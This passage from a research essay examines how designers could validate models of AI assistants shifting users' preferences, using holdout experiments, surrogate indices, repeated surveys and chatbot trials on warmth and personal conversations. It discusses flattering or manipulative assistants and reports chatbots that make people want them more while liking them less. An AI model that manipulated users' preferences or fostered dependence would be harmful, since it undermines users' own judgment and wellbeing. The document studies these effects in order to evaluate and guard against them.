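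However, people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a difference far too large to be chance. An analyst with only the logs might have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably worse for its users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust the valuations more, though they accept that some readers will prefer logged behaviour to survey answers. Either way, a company validating a model of preferences cannot assume that usage can replace valuations.

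Missing people could also have biased the study. Only about 4% of those who saw the invitation answered the question about money, and people in the ad-free group were more likely to complete the survey (3.1% against 2.4%). If ads had driven the people who hate them off Facebook, the survey would have missed them. The researchers found little sign that this had happened. The median user in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and the two medians differed by 11 days. When the researchers added imaginary users to close that gap and gave them all either the lowest or the highest valuations, the difference between the groups' valuations stayed insignificant. These checks are reassuring, although five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, at the time.

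The study's comparison does not separate a lasting change in taste from the present annoyance or usefulness of ads. Ad-free users were valuing Facebook without ads, and the others were valuing it with them, so the two effects could cancel out. Using Google's method, the researchers could have separated them by showing both groups the same ads for a while before the survey. They did split users into thirds by how long they had been on Facebook. If ads changed valuations gradually, we would expect the difference between the groups to be widest among the longest-standing users, but the researchers found no significant difference in any third.

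No one used a model to predict the result in advance, either. The researchers registered the survey in 2022, but the experiment had begun nine years earlier without a registered plan.

### From a holdout to a test of the model

Suppose a designer has a model of how much people prefer confiding in an AI to confiding in a friend, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the holdout starts, the designer publicly registers the model's predictions, such as a mean of 52 after a year with the assistant and 47 without it, with a standard deviation of 25 in both arms. Registering them in advance matters because a designer can adjust almost any model to fit a known result. Even a partial look at the data weakens a registration. Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026), in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, registered a three-month experiment with three kinds of online advertising after they had explored part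 of the sample. They disclose this, but a reader cannot tell how far the early look shaped their plans.

The designer should register the whole distribution in each arm, because opposite changes can cancel out in the mean. If withholding the assistant moves half the people up by 10 points and half down by 10, regardless of where they started, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises from 25 to 26.9.

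Next the designer decides how large an error in the predicted baseline would matter for the penalty. In the earlier example with a warm and a reserved policy, at $\lambda = 1$, training selected the wrong policy once the predicted baseline was more than half a point too high on the 10-point scale, or 5 points on the 100-point scale. A smaller error would reverse the ranking of policies whose penalised scores are closer together, so a cautious designer might tolerate no more than 1 point out of 100.

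This margin determines how many people the company needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two arms at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. With $\sigma = 25$ and $\Delta = 1$, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 = 9,800. If 40% of people drop out before the end, the company has to start with 9,800 / 0.6, or about 16,300.

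| Difference to detect (points) | People needed per arm | Recruits per arm if 40% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 390 | 650 |
| 2 | 2,450 | 4,100 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 16,300 |
| 0.5 | 39,200 | 65,300 |

A holdout needs few people to settle a large disagreement between models. The two models that fitted the same logs predicted scores of 6 and 3 after six months without the assistant. That is a difference of 30 points on this scale, and by the formula 11 people per arm would be enough to detect it. The company would still have to wait, because the two predictions start from the same score and move apart by only 5 points a month.

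Recruiting more people makes up for the lost numbers, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose the true mean in the holdout arm is 50, but the 40% who drop out would have averaged 55, perhaps because people who badly want an assistant find another one. Those who stay average 46.7, an error of 3.3 points that remains however many people the company recruits.

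The company then withholds the assistant for the year, gives both arms the same version for a short time and measures preferences with the same questions or choices. (Asking can itself change people, so it is safer to ask each person only once.)

When comparing the results with the registered predictions, the designer should pass the model only if the whole confidence interval for its error lies within the margin. If the lack of a significant error counted as a pass, a small enough study would validate any model. With 9,800 people per arm, the 95% interval for the difference between arms extends 0.7 points either way. A model that predicted a difference of 5 points therefore passes only if the measured difference is between 4.7 and 5.3, and even a perfect model would fail about 40% of the time. Giving a perfect model an 80% chance of passing takes about 13,100 people per arm, which means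 recruiting nearly 22,000 per arm if the dropout rate is the same.

The designer should check the model's predicted level in the holdout arm as well as the predicted difference between arms. A model that doesn't account for a hard winter could be wrong by 4 points in both arms and still get the difference right. The penalty compares people's preferences with the predicted baseline, so it would include the 4-point error.

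If the model passes, the result supports it only for the policies the company tested and perhaps for others like them. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a method for predicting long-run effects works well only among experiments of the same class, and that applying a method learned from notification experiments to ranking changes could be very misleading. A designer should expect the same of a preference model, so a pass on an assistant that declines personal conversation is little evidence that the model can predict the effects of an assistant that flatters.

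### Costs and ethics

A sample of 16,300 per arm is small for a platform with millions of users. Time and labour are bigger obstacles. Engineers have to maintain an old version alongside the new one, and people in the holdout miss out on improvements. Hohnhold and colleagues describe long-term studies as a lot of work, expensive and slow. Each of theirs took about three months, so they had what they called "extremely small data at Google". The company also has to recognise the same person throughout. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a 78-day experiment in which anyone who logged out or reset their browser cookie counted as a new user.

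Researchers can run some holdouts without the platform's help. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension, and found that hiding 82% of ads raised time on the platform by only 6%. Participants in such a study know they are in one, which answers part of the objection about consent. But even with 1,810 people split into two equal arms, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 3.3 points or more on the preference scale.

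If the assistant does people good, the holdout group goes without that benefit. Assigning people when they sign up, as Facebook does, at least avoids taking away something they already rely on. It also gives a better answer, because taking an assistant away from someone shows how she reacts to losing it, and that may be very different from how she would be if she had never used it.

The opposite worry is that the company leaves people exposed to a manipulative assistant for the sake of an experiment. This worry has little force when everyone already has the suspect system, because the holdout then exposes nobody new and spares a few. It has much more force for a policy the company has not released. Platforms have run comparable experiments. Sigerson and colleagues describe one in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, including those against clickbait,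 and was still following them two years later. Consent is difficult because telling people what the experiment is about may change how they behave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that no institutional review board, the usual ethics check for research on people, reviewed their study.

A company can reduce the harm by agreeing in advance when to stop. Microsoft ended one test early after it replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with a button for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people were clicking because they were confused. Stopping was right for the users, but it meant that nobody learned the long-run effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, especially when the treatment is obviously bad, so platforms have less long-run evidence about harmful changes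 than about good ones. An anti-manipulation penalty needs a model that is right about strongly manipulative policies, and a responsible company would not leave such a policy running for a year. It could test milder versions and extrapolate, but in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the learned model made by far its largest errors about natural preferences on the two unpenalised policies.

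## The view that short-run measures can stand in for long-run ones

A company that won't leave a strongly manipulative policy running for a year can still run it for a few weeks and use the results to predict its effects over the full year. Most platforms already predict long-term effects from short experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can't run a year-long holdout for each one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that companies gain more from trying more ideas in short tests than they lose by not measuring long-term effects directly. Companies that replace an assistant's underlying model every few months have a further reason to use short tests, because a one-year experiment would give results for a product they no longer offer.

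On this view, the designer should measure surrogates after a few weeks, use them to estimate the effect after a year, and compare the preference-dynamics model's prediction with that estimate.

### How a surrogate index works

The standard method comes from Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*. A surrogate index is a prediction of the long-run outcome from one or more surrogates and the user's characteristics. The designer needs two datasets. One covers past users and contains their characteristics $X$ from before the study, their surrogates $S$ and their long-run outcome $Y$. The other is the new experiment, which contains $X$, $S$ and the randomly assigned arm $W$, but no $Y$ because the year isn't over. The designer fits the outcome in the data on past users,

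$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,],$$

uses the fit to predict $Y$ for everyone in the experiment, and subtracts the average prediction in one arm from the average in the other.

Suppose the outcome is how much people prefer confiding in an AI to confiding in a friend after a year, from 0 to 100. The surrogates are the same score after a month and the percentage of personal problems people took to the assistant in that month. Among past users the best fit is

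$$\text{year score} = 10 + 0.6 \times \text{month score} + 0.3 \times \text{percentage}.$$

In the new experiment, people with a warm assistant have an average month score of 45 and bring it an average of 30% of their problems. For people with a reserved assistant, the averages are 42 and 24%. The predicted year scores are 46 for the warm group and 42.4 for the reserved group, so the estimated effect of warmth on the year score is 3.6 points.

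Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-assistance programme for people on welfare in California. A randomised trial had followed its participants for nine years. The researchers set aside the long-run results for one site, Riverside, fitted the index to 13,725 people at three other sites, and applied it to the 5,445 people in the Riverside trial. The programme had raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the effect so far will continue.

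| Quarters of data used | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then declined, so the effect over six quarters was nearly double the long-run effect. The index came close to the long-run effect with the same six quarters of data, but with only one quarter it did worse than the simple alternative. One quarter out of 36 is about the same share as ten days out of a year, and many platform experiments last about ten days.

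### What has to be true

The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the formulas, $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

Assignment to the arms has to be unconfounded, meaning that nothing unmeasured affects both which arm someone is in and how she would turn out:

$$W \perp \big(Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)\big) \mid X,$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are her outcomes with and without the treatment, and likewise for $S$. Coin flips guarantee this. Letting users choose between the warm and the reserved assistant would break it, because the people who choose warmth may already have been drifting towards AI. Randomisation also helps only with the people who are in the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments contain too many heavy users and can miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test.

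The next assumption is surrogacy, which Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed for medicine:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

Using surrogates assumes that the whole effect of the treatment passes through them and that nothing unmeasured affects both them and the outcome. For preferences, this means that two similar users with the same scores and habits after a month must have the same expected preference after a year, even if one spends the other eleven months with a warm assistant and the other with a reserved one. That is hard to believe when the assistant talks to them every day. Prentice similarly noted that mortality in the first two years of a trial can stand in for overall mortality only if death rates after that do not depend on the treatment. Sigerson and colleagues say that a permanent change to a digital service violates the assumption by definition,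 because it continues to affect people after the experiment.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose differences in preference fade by 10% a month and the warm assistant adds one point every month. Its effect is 1 point after one month and 7.2 points after twelve. Among past users whose assistant did not shift their preferences, a one-point difference after the first month would shrink to 0.3 by the twelfth. A surrogate index fitted to these users would therefore predict a twelve-month effect of 0.3 points instead of 7.2.

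*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles continuing treatments by chaining short-term predictions. It uses data from the experimental period to predict each interval's surrogates from the previous interval's, and then the outcome from the last interval's surrogates. In the example, the effect is 1 point after one month and 1.9 after two. If the monthly push is constant, a designer can use these two numbers to calculate the push and how quickly its effect fades, and then project a long-run effect of 7.2 points. But this is itself a model of how preferences change, and its projection will be wrong if the push weakens as users get bored or strengthens after an update. If the projection differs from the prediction of the preference-dynamics model under test, the designer can't tell which is wrong.

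The last assumption is comparability. If $P$ records which dataset a person belongs to, then

$$P \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

People in the experiment must have the same expected outcome as past users with the same surrogates and characteristics. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people who aren't interested, so clicks no longer predict purchases in the same way. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as another surrogate would reduce the error.

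Comparability is least likely to hold when someone is trying to move the surrogate. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe called this metric gaming. For example, a team notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. An anti-manipulation objective could unintentionally have the same effect. If the penalty depends on a one-month surrogate, training rewards policies that keep preferences in place for a month, whatever happens to them later.

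Prentice concluded that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Some summary of blood-pressure readings might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the share of problems people take to the assistant might be a good surrogate when comparing two levels of warmth but a bad one when comparing two ways of remembering what users said.

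Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions together have no testable implications when only the two datasets are available. The researchers could test them on the GAIN data because they had the long-run outcomes. For employment, surrogacy clearly failed with up to three quarters of data and looked roughly acceptable after five. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Long-run employment was about 1.1 points lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same surrogates and characteristics.

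The estimate from the index was still nearly right, probably because an error shared by both arms cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. But the error would remain in the predicted baseline that an anti-manipulation penalty uses, as with the hard winter in the holdout example.

Athey and colleagues also calculated that, with six quarters of surrogates but no surrogacy assumption, the effect on employment could be anything from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The index's apparent precision therefore comes largely from an assumption that a designer usually cannot check.

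### The surrogate paradox

If surrogacy fails, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. In a linear model, the long-run effect is

$$\tau_Y = \gamma\,\tau_S + \delta,$$

where $\tau_S$ is the effect on the surrogate, $\gamma$ is the conversion factor from surrogate to outcome, and $\delta$ is the direct effect, the part that bypasses the surrogate.

Suppose a company adds a feature that helps users rehearse difficult conversations with their friends. After a month, users' willingness to confide in friends is up by 2 points. In the past, each point gained in the first month has corresponded to a gain of 0.5 points a year later, so the index predicts a long-run gain of 1 point. But the feature also makes the assistant a more satisfying confidant, which slowly makes friends less appealing in ways that don't show up in the first month. If this direct effect is −1.5 points, the true long-run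 change is 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 points. The designer would approve the feature because the index predicts that users will become more willing to confide in friends, when the feature actually makes them less willing.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions in the medical literature. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, adds that it can happen even when the surrogate and outcome are strongly positively correlated.

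The paradox can arise without a direct effect if people differ in how they respond. Suppose the feature raises the surrogate by 3 points for half the users, whose long-run preferences do not depend on the surrogate. For the other half, it lowers the surrogate by 1 point, and each surrogate point adds 1 point to the long-run outcome. Averaged over all users, the feature raises the surrogate by 1 point, and each surrogate point adds 0.5 points to the outcome. The average outcome still falls by 0.5 points, because the feature lowers the surrogate for the only users whose long-run preferences depend on it.

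Researchers have since found ways to limit the problem. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites testable conditions that rule out the paradox for average effects, and bounds on the share of people who are harmed despite a good surrogate result. People who run experiments on platforms think sign reversals are rare, at least for business outcomes. This is less reassuring for a designer worried about manipulation than for a product manager, because a policy that pleases people now and changes them later is the kind of case where one would expect a direct effect.

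### Learning the conversion factor

Designers can get the conversion factor from logs or from past experiments. Logs are plentiful but confounded. Lonely people may confide in an assistant in their first month and still prefer it a year later because they are lonely. Loneliness would then account for some of the relation between their early and later scores, and an index fitted to the logs would exaggerate how long an induced change lasts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding can bias the index even if the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogates. Randomising the new experiment does not remove the confounding, because it lies between the surrogates and the outcome.

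Workshop participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever eliminate confounding between short-term and long-term engagement. Even so, two organisations that used indices fitted to logs reported that the estimated effects correlated strongly with the true long-run effects. A biased index can rank product changes well enough to decide which to launch, but its confidence intervals are often too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about confounding.

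The company can learn the conversion factor from past experiments that ran long enough to measure both effects. It plots each trial's long-run effect against its short-run effect, and the slope of the line through the points is the factor. Random assignment spreads lonely people evenly between the arms, apart from chance, so loneliness no longer systematically distorts the relation. Workshop participants broadly preferred this method where it is possible.

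Companies often cannot use past experiments to check whether an index of short-run measures can stand in for a long-run one, because they need at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and in practice many more. Even a large archive can contain less information than its size suggests. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and found that, for the median candidate surrogate, a few experiments dominated the fit so heavily that the archive held only about as much information as ten experiments. A company that wants to learn about preferences will have even less data to use, because few of its old experiments will have measured them.

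### Noise that looks like a relation

Chance also biases the slope. Suppose a company runs many experiments in which the treatment does nothing. In some of them, the treatment arm happens to get slightly more people who are lonely, so it scores higher than the control arm after both a month and a year. In others it gets fewer, and both scores are lower. Plotted together, the experiments show a clear relation between the estimated short-run and long-run effects, although the treatment had no effect in any of them.

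If the estimated effects are the true ones plus noise, as in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), then across experiments with $n$ people per arm

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\tau_S, \hat\tau_Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\tau_S, \tau_Y) + \frac{2\omega}{n},$$

where $\omega$ is the covariance between the two measures across individual people. Let both scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.6, so that $\omega$ = 0.6 × 25 × 25 = 375. With 5,000 people per arm, the noise adds a covariance of 0.15, and the variance of the noise in the short-run effect is 2 × 625 / 5,000 = 0.25. If no treatment does anything, the slope is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. This is the slope the designer would have found in the logs, so the experiments have brought back the confounding they were supposed to remove.

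Larger experiments help if some treatments have short-run effects. Suppose the true short-run effects have a variance of 0.25 but none lasts, so the correct slope is zero. The estimated slope is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 with 5,000 people per arm and about 0.05 with 50,000.

Splitting each experiment removes the bias without recruiting more people. The company randomly divides each experiment's users into two halves, both containing people from every arm, and estimates the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. An excess of lonely people in one half's treatment arm doesn't predict an excess in the other's, so the noise no longer contributes to the covariance on average. The company should also replace the variance in the denominator with the covariance between the two halves' short-run effects. Otherwise, noise in the short-run effect makes the slope too flat.

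Provenzano used this split to show that removing the shared noise isn't always wise. He wanted to find which of 69 candidate measures best tracks a slow outcome, such as a customer's value over time. In his worked example, the true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 for measure A and 0.8 for measure B. Shared noise adds 1.0 and 0.4, for totals of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise leaves the order unchanged but reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The company would therefore need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as before. In a simulation based on Zalando's archive, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs in the right order, and the most aggressive correction 64%.

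The result depends on the fact that, in Zalando's archive, measures that correlate with the outcome across customers also tend to correlate with it across treatments. Provenzano notes that earlier researchers expected the opposite. People who click more also buy more, but clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. Manipulation looks more like the clickbait case. People who like an assistant may use it more and be better served by it, but flattery raises use and serves them worse. A designer who needs the size of the conversion factor, not just a ranking of measures, has another reason to remove the noise.

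### The same question, asked sooner

The simplest surrogate is the outcome itself, measured early. To predict an effect on daily use after six months, a company can look at daily use this week. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate and report that it is often hard to beat with a more elaborate index.

There are good reasons to use a short-run measure directly in place of a long-run one. If the outcome is an average over the whole year, the first month is already part of it. The method doesn't need a fitted conversion factor, which confounding and shared noise could distort. The measure is also easy to understand, whereas a team will soon stop trusting a complicated index if it can't explain why the index moved. And companies mostly judge short-run measures by whether they lead to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. At Netflix, the decision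 after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

In the GAIN data, the early effect on employment had the right sign from the first quarter, so it would have led to the right decision about the programme. But after six quarters the estimate was nearly twice as large as the long-run effect. An error like that matters for an anti-manipulation penalty, which depends on the size of the shift.

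For preferences, the autosurrogate is the same preference score measured after a month instead of a year. It at least measures preferences, while clicks and hours of use might not, as the Facebook study of ads suggests. But a slow drift of 0.01 points a day, as in the earlier example, would be only 0.14 points on the 10-point scale after two weeks. The company could detect this with about 5,000 people per arm if the standard deviation is 2.5, but could not tell whether the drift would continue for the rest of the year.

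*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), which tests its framework on a large recommendation system, argues that the best short-run measure also depends on the size of the experiment. In a small experiment, a precise measure that tracks the outcome loosely can be more useful than a noisy one that tracks it closely. Noise matters less with more people, so preference scores, which are probably noisier than message counts, become more attractive as the experiment grows.

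### What nobody seems to have checked

As the workshop agreed, a surrogate needs checking against at least some long experiments. Researchers have done this for behaviour and money. Besides the GAIN study, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. The two estimates of the effect were indistinguishable after the first month. But neither these studies nor the public evidence that Sigerson and colleagues collect compares a surrogate with preferences measured a year or more later. A company may have made such a comparison without publishing it.

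The Facebook study comes closest to testing this view, but it had no valuations from the early months. If Facebook had asked some users in each group for their valuations in 2013, the researchers could have checked whether the early difference between the groups predicted the later one, though only for advertising.

Athey and colleagues suggest a partial check that takes less than the full period, which is to predict an intermediate outcome and compare the prediction with what happens. A designer could use scores after one month to predict scores after three, and drop the surrogate if the prediction fails. If the prediction succeeds, the case for using the surrogate over a year is stronger, though a slow change might still be too small to notice after three months.

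They also hope that researchers will build a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in several trials, so that later trials can rely on them. A library for preferences would need several long holdouts that measure preferences both early and late. Fitting an index to individual users requires an early and a late score from each person. If one of the surrogates is a survey answer, the company has to question the same person twice, and the first survey may affect her answers to the second. Comparing average effects across experiments avoids this, because the company can ask one random group after a month and another after a year. Using different groups also keeps their sampling errors separate, as splitting does, but each long holdout then provides only one data point.

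## The view that people should be asked, repeatedly

Checking a surrogate requires measuring the outcome it is supposed to predict, which here is people's preferences. The most direct way to measure them is to ask people what they want. On this view, the designer should randomly assign people to different assistants and ask them the same questions before and after they use them. The model passes only if it predicts how the answers change in each group. A long holdout could use the same questions, but people who hold this view worry less about the experiment's length than about whether behaviour measures preferences at all.

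### Why behaviour can mislead

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The guest might want more, or might hope the host will take the bowl away. The host cannot tell which by looking at the bowl, and a platform that only records what people watch cannot tell whether they want more of it.

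Their model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough, which happens with probability $p$. They call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self gets to decide only when the impulsive one isn't hooked. After each item it stays interested with probability $q$. While it is interested, an item is worth $v$ to it on average, and afterwards nothing. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth $W$. The expected session length $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ to the reflective self are

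$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},$$

provided that the benefit is positive. Otherwise she stays away.

When $v = 3$ and $W = 1$, people on a service with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$ watch 10 videos on average, want all of them and get a benefit of 20. On a service with $q = 0.75$ and $p = 6/7$, they also watch 10 on average, but they want only the first 4 and get a benefit of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if a platform can change only moreishness, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no benefit, and she quits if moreishness rises any further.

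They acknowledge that their users are static, so this isn't a model of preference change. But the same ambiguity arises when behaviour changes. If a user's sessions grow from 4 videos to 10 over six months, she may have come to value the content for longer (a higher $q$) or may have got hooked (a higher $p$). A preference-dynamics model fitted to session lengths would infer the same change in preference either way, and could predict her next session equally well.

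A survey can separate the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time they do spend. On the second service, people would say they want to watch 4 videos but would watch 10. Surveys produce far less data than logs, so the paper recommends using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform could also suggest breaks and see whether people leave when they reach one, or check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. But to interpret this behaviour, the designer has to assume something about how a break affects people.

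The argument depends on treating the preferences people have on reflection as their real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues do this openly, and it seems reasonable when someone eats more potato chips than she thinks she should. It is less clearly reasonable when someone says she ought to confide in an assistant less but is glad each time she confides in it.

### Why ask before as well as after

Asking beforehand makes the comparison between groups more precise. If people's first and last answers correlate at $\rho$, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the variance of the comparison by $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.6$, the holdout that needed 9,800 people per arm to detect a one-point difference would need only about 6,300. First answers also show whether the groups were alike to begin with. But the first survey may change people's later answers, a problem known as survey reactivity.

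The groups still have to be random, because people's answers can drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant.

Researchers have recently run three trials of roughly this kind with chatbots. None was designed to test a preference-dynamics model, but each produced results that such a model should be able to predict.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford with 3,534 people. The researchers trained a vector that makes a language model seek a relationship with its user. They made five versions of one chatbot by adding or subtracting different amounts of this vector inside Llama 3.1 70B. The warmest version joked, showed emotion and claimed experiences of its own,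 while the coldest was formal and distant.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All measures run from 0 to 100.

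| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
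| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

The first row bears on mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, two of the psychological effects that Curmei and colleagues wrote as equations. If mere exposure were the only effect, people would come to like both the cold and the warm chatbots more as they saw more of them. But ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, while ratings of the warm ones fell by 0.17. This fits hedonic adaptation better, under which both ratings return to a common baseline.

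Four weeks are too short to show where the ratings end up, because two different models fit the drop in the warm versions' lead from 11 points to 4. If the lead keeps shrinking by 0.36 points a session, the cold versions overtake the warm ones in the seventh week and are 3 points ahead by the fortieth session. If the ratings approach a common baseline instead, the lead shrinks by about 5% a session, and the warm versions are still about 1.4 points ahead at the fortieth session.

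A model in which the effect grows in proportion to warmth would fail, because the moderately warm version scored highest for engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, and people liked the warmest version less. A designer who tested only the extremes would therefore underestimate the effect of the version in between. This matters because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the moderately warm version.

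The result on wanting future companionship supports models in which influence builds up with repeated contact. After a single session, the warm versions had no clear effect on this wish a month later (+1.3 points, which could be chance). Warmth was randomly assigned within each study, so each effect is a fair comparison. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the long or short study, so the difference between the two effects is weaker evidence.

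### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue it). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they were when the week's conversations ended.

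Suppose a preference-dynamics model gives each person a single score for the chatbot, fitted to the engagement ratings. It correctly predicts that the gap in those ratings between the warm and cold versions will shrink from 11 points to 4. If the designer uses the same score to predict wanting, the model implies that the gap in wanting will shrink too. The trial's estimates imply that the gap in sadness instead widened by roughly a point a week, though this result is only just significant ($p = 0.045$).

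The size of an anti-manipulation penalty therefore depends on whether the designer measures the distance between preferences by liking or by wanting. By week four, the warm chatbot's effect on liking has mostly faded, so a penalty based on liking is small, even though the effect on wanting is still growing. Such a penalty could allow a policy that makes people want something they no longer enjoy much, even if the model predicts liking accurately.

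Individual trajectories are consistent with this. Liking fell while wanting rose for 23% of participants, and both rose for 45%. The first pattern was more common with the warm versions, by about one extra person in every 23.

The measure of wanting is the weak point, because being sad that a conversation has ended is not quite the same as wanting another. Most of the rise also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The question was worded the same every Friday, but on the last Friday it was about a permanent ending. A model that predicted no change in wanting over the first three weeks would have been nearly right, and it is unclear whether the final jump should count against it.

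The study also measured what people did, not just what they said. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more than the cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. The question about future companionship is stronger evidence for wanting. It was about AI in general and had the same wording at the start and the end.

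### A month of personal conversations

The 28-day trial with OpenAI that Shi and colleagues analysed measured the preference in the running example more directly. The 981 participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On days 1 and 28, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

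| Conversations | Chose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Change (points) | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

Of the two models that fitted the same logs, one attributed the woman's growing preference for AI to ordinary life and the other to the assistant. If ordinary life were the whole explanation, the preference should have grown about equally in all three groups, but it did not. This is evidence against the first model, at least over a month, and for models in which the effect depends on what people talk about.

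The open-ended group's result also fits poorly with a model in which the shift is proportional to the amount of emotional support. In the personal group, 43.1% of conversations were mainly emotional support, against 9.6% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group. Preference for AI rose by 12.8 points in the personal group relative to the non-personal group, so proportionality predicts a rise of about 2.9 points in the open-ended group. The measured rise was 10.7 points. Perhaps a few emotional conversations are enough to produce most of the shift, or perhaps it matters that people in the open-ended group brought up the subject themselves.

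The model also needs to predict the two halves of the table separately, because the difference between them cannot distinguish someone who adds a confidant from someone who replaces one. In the choice model from the beginning, only the difference between the assistant's score and the friend's matters, so the assistant can gain only what the friend loses, but here people could tick both. In the open-ended group, AI gained more than humans lost, and the fall for humans was not significantly larger than in the non-personal group.

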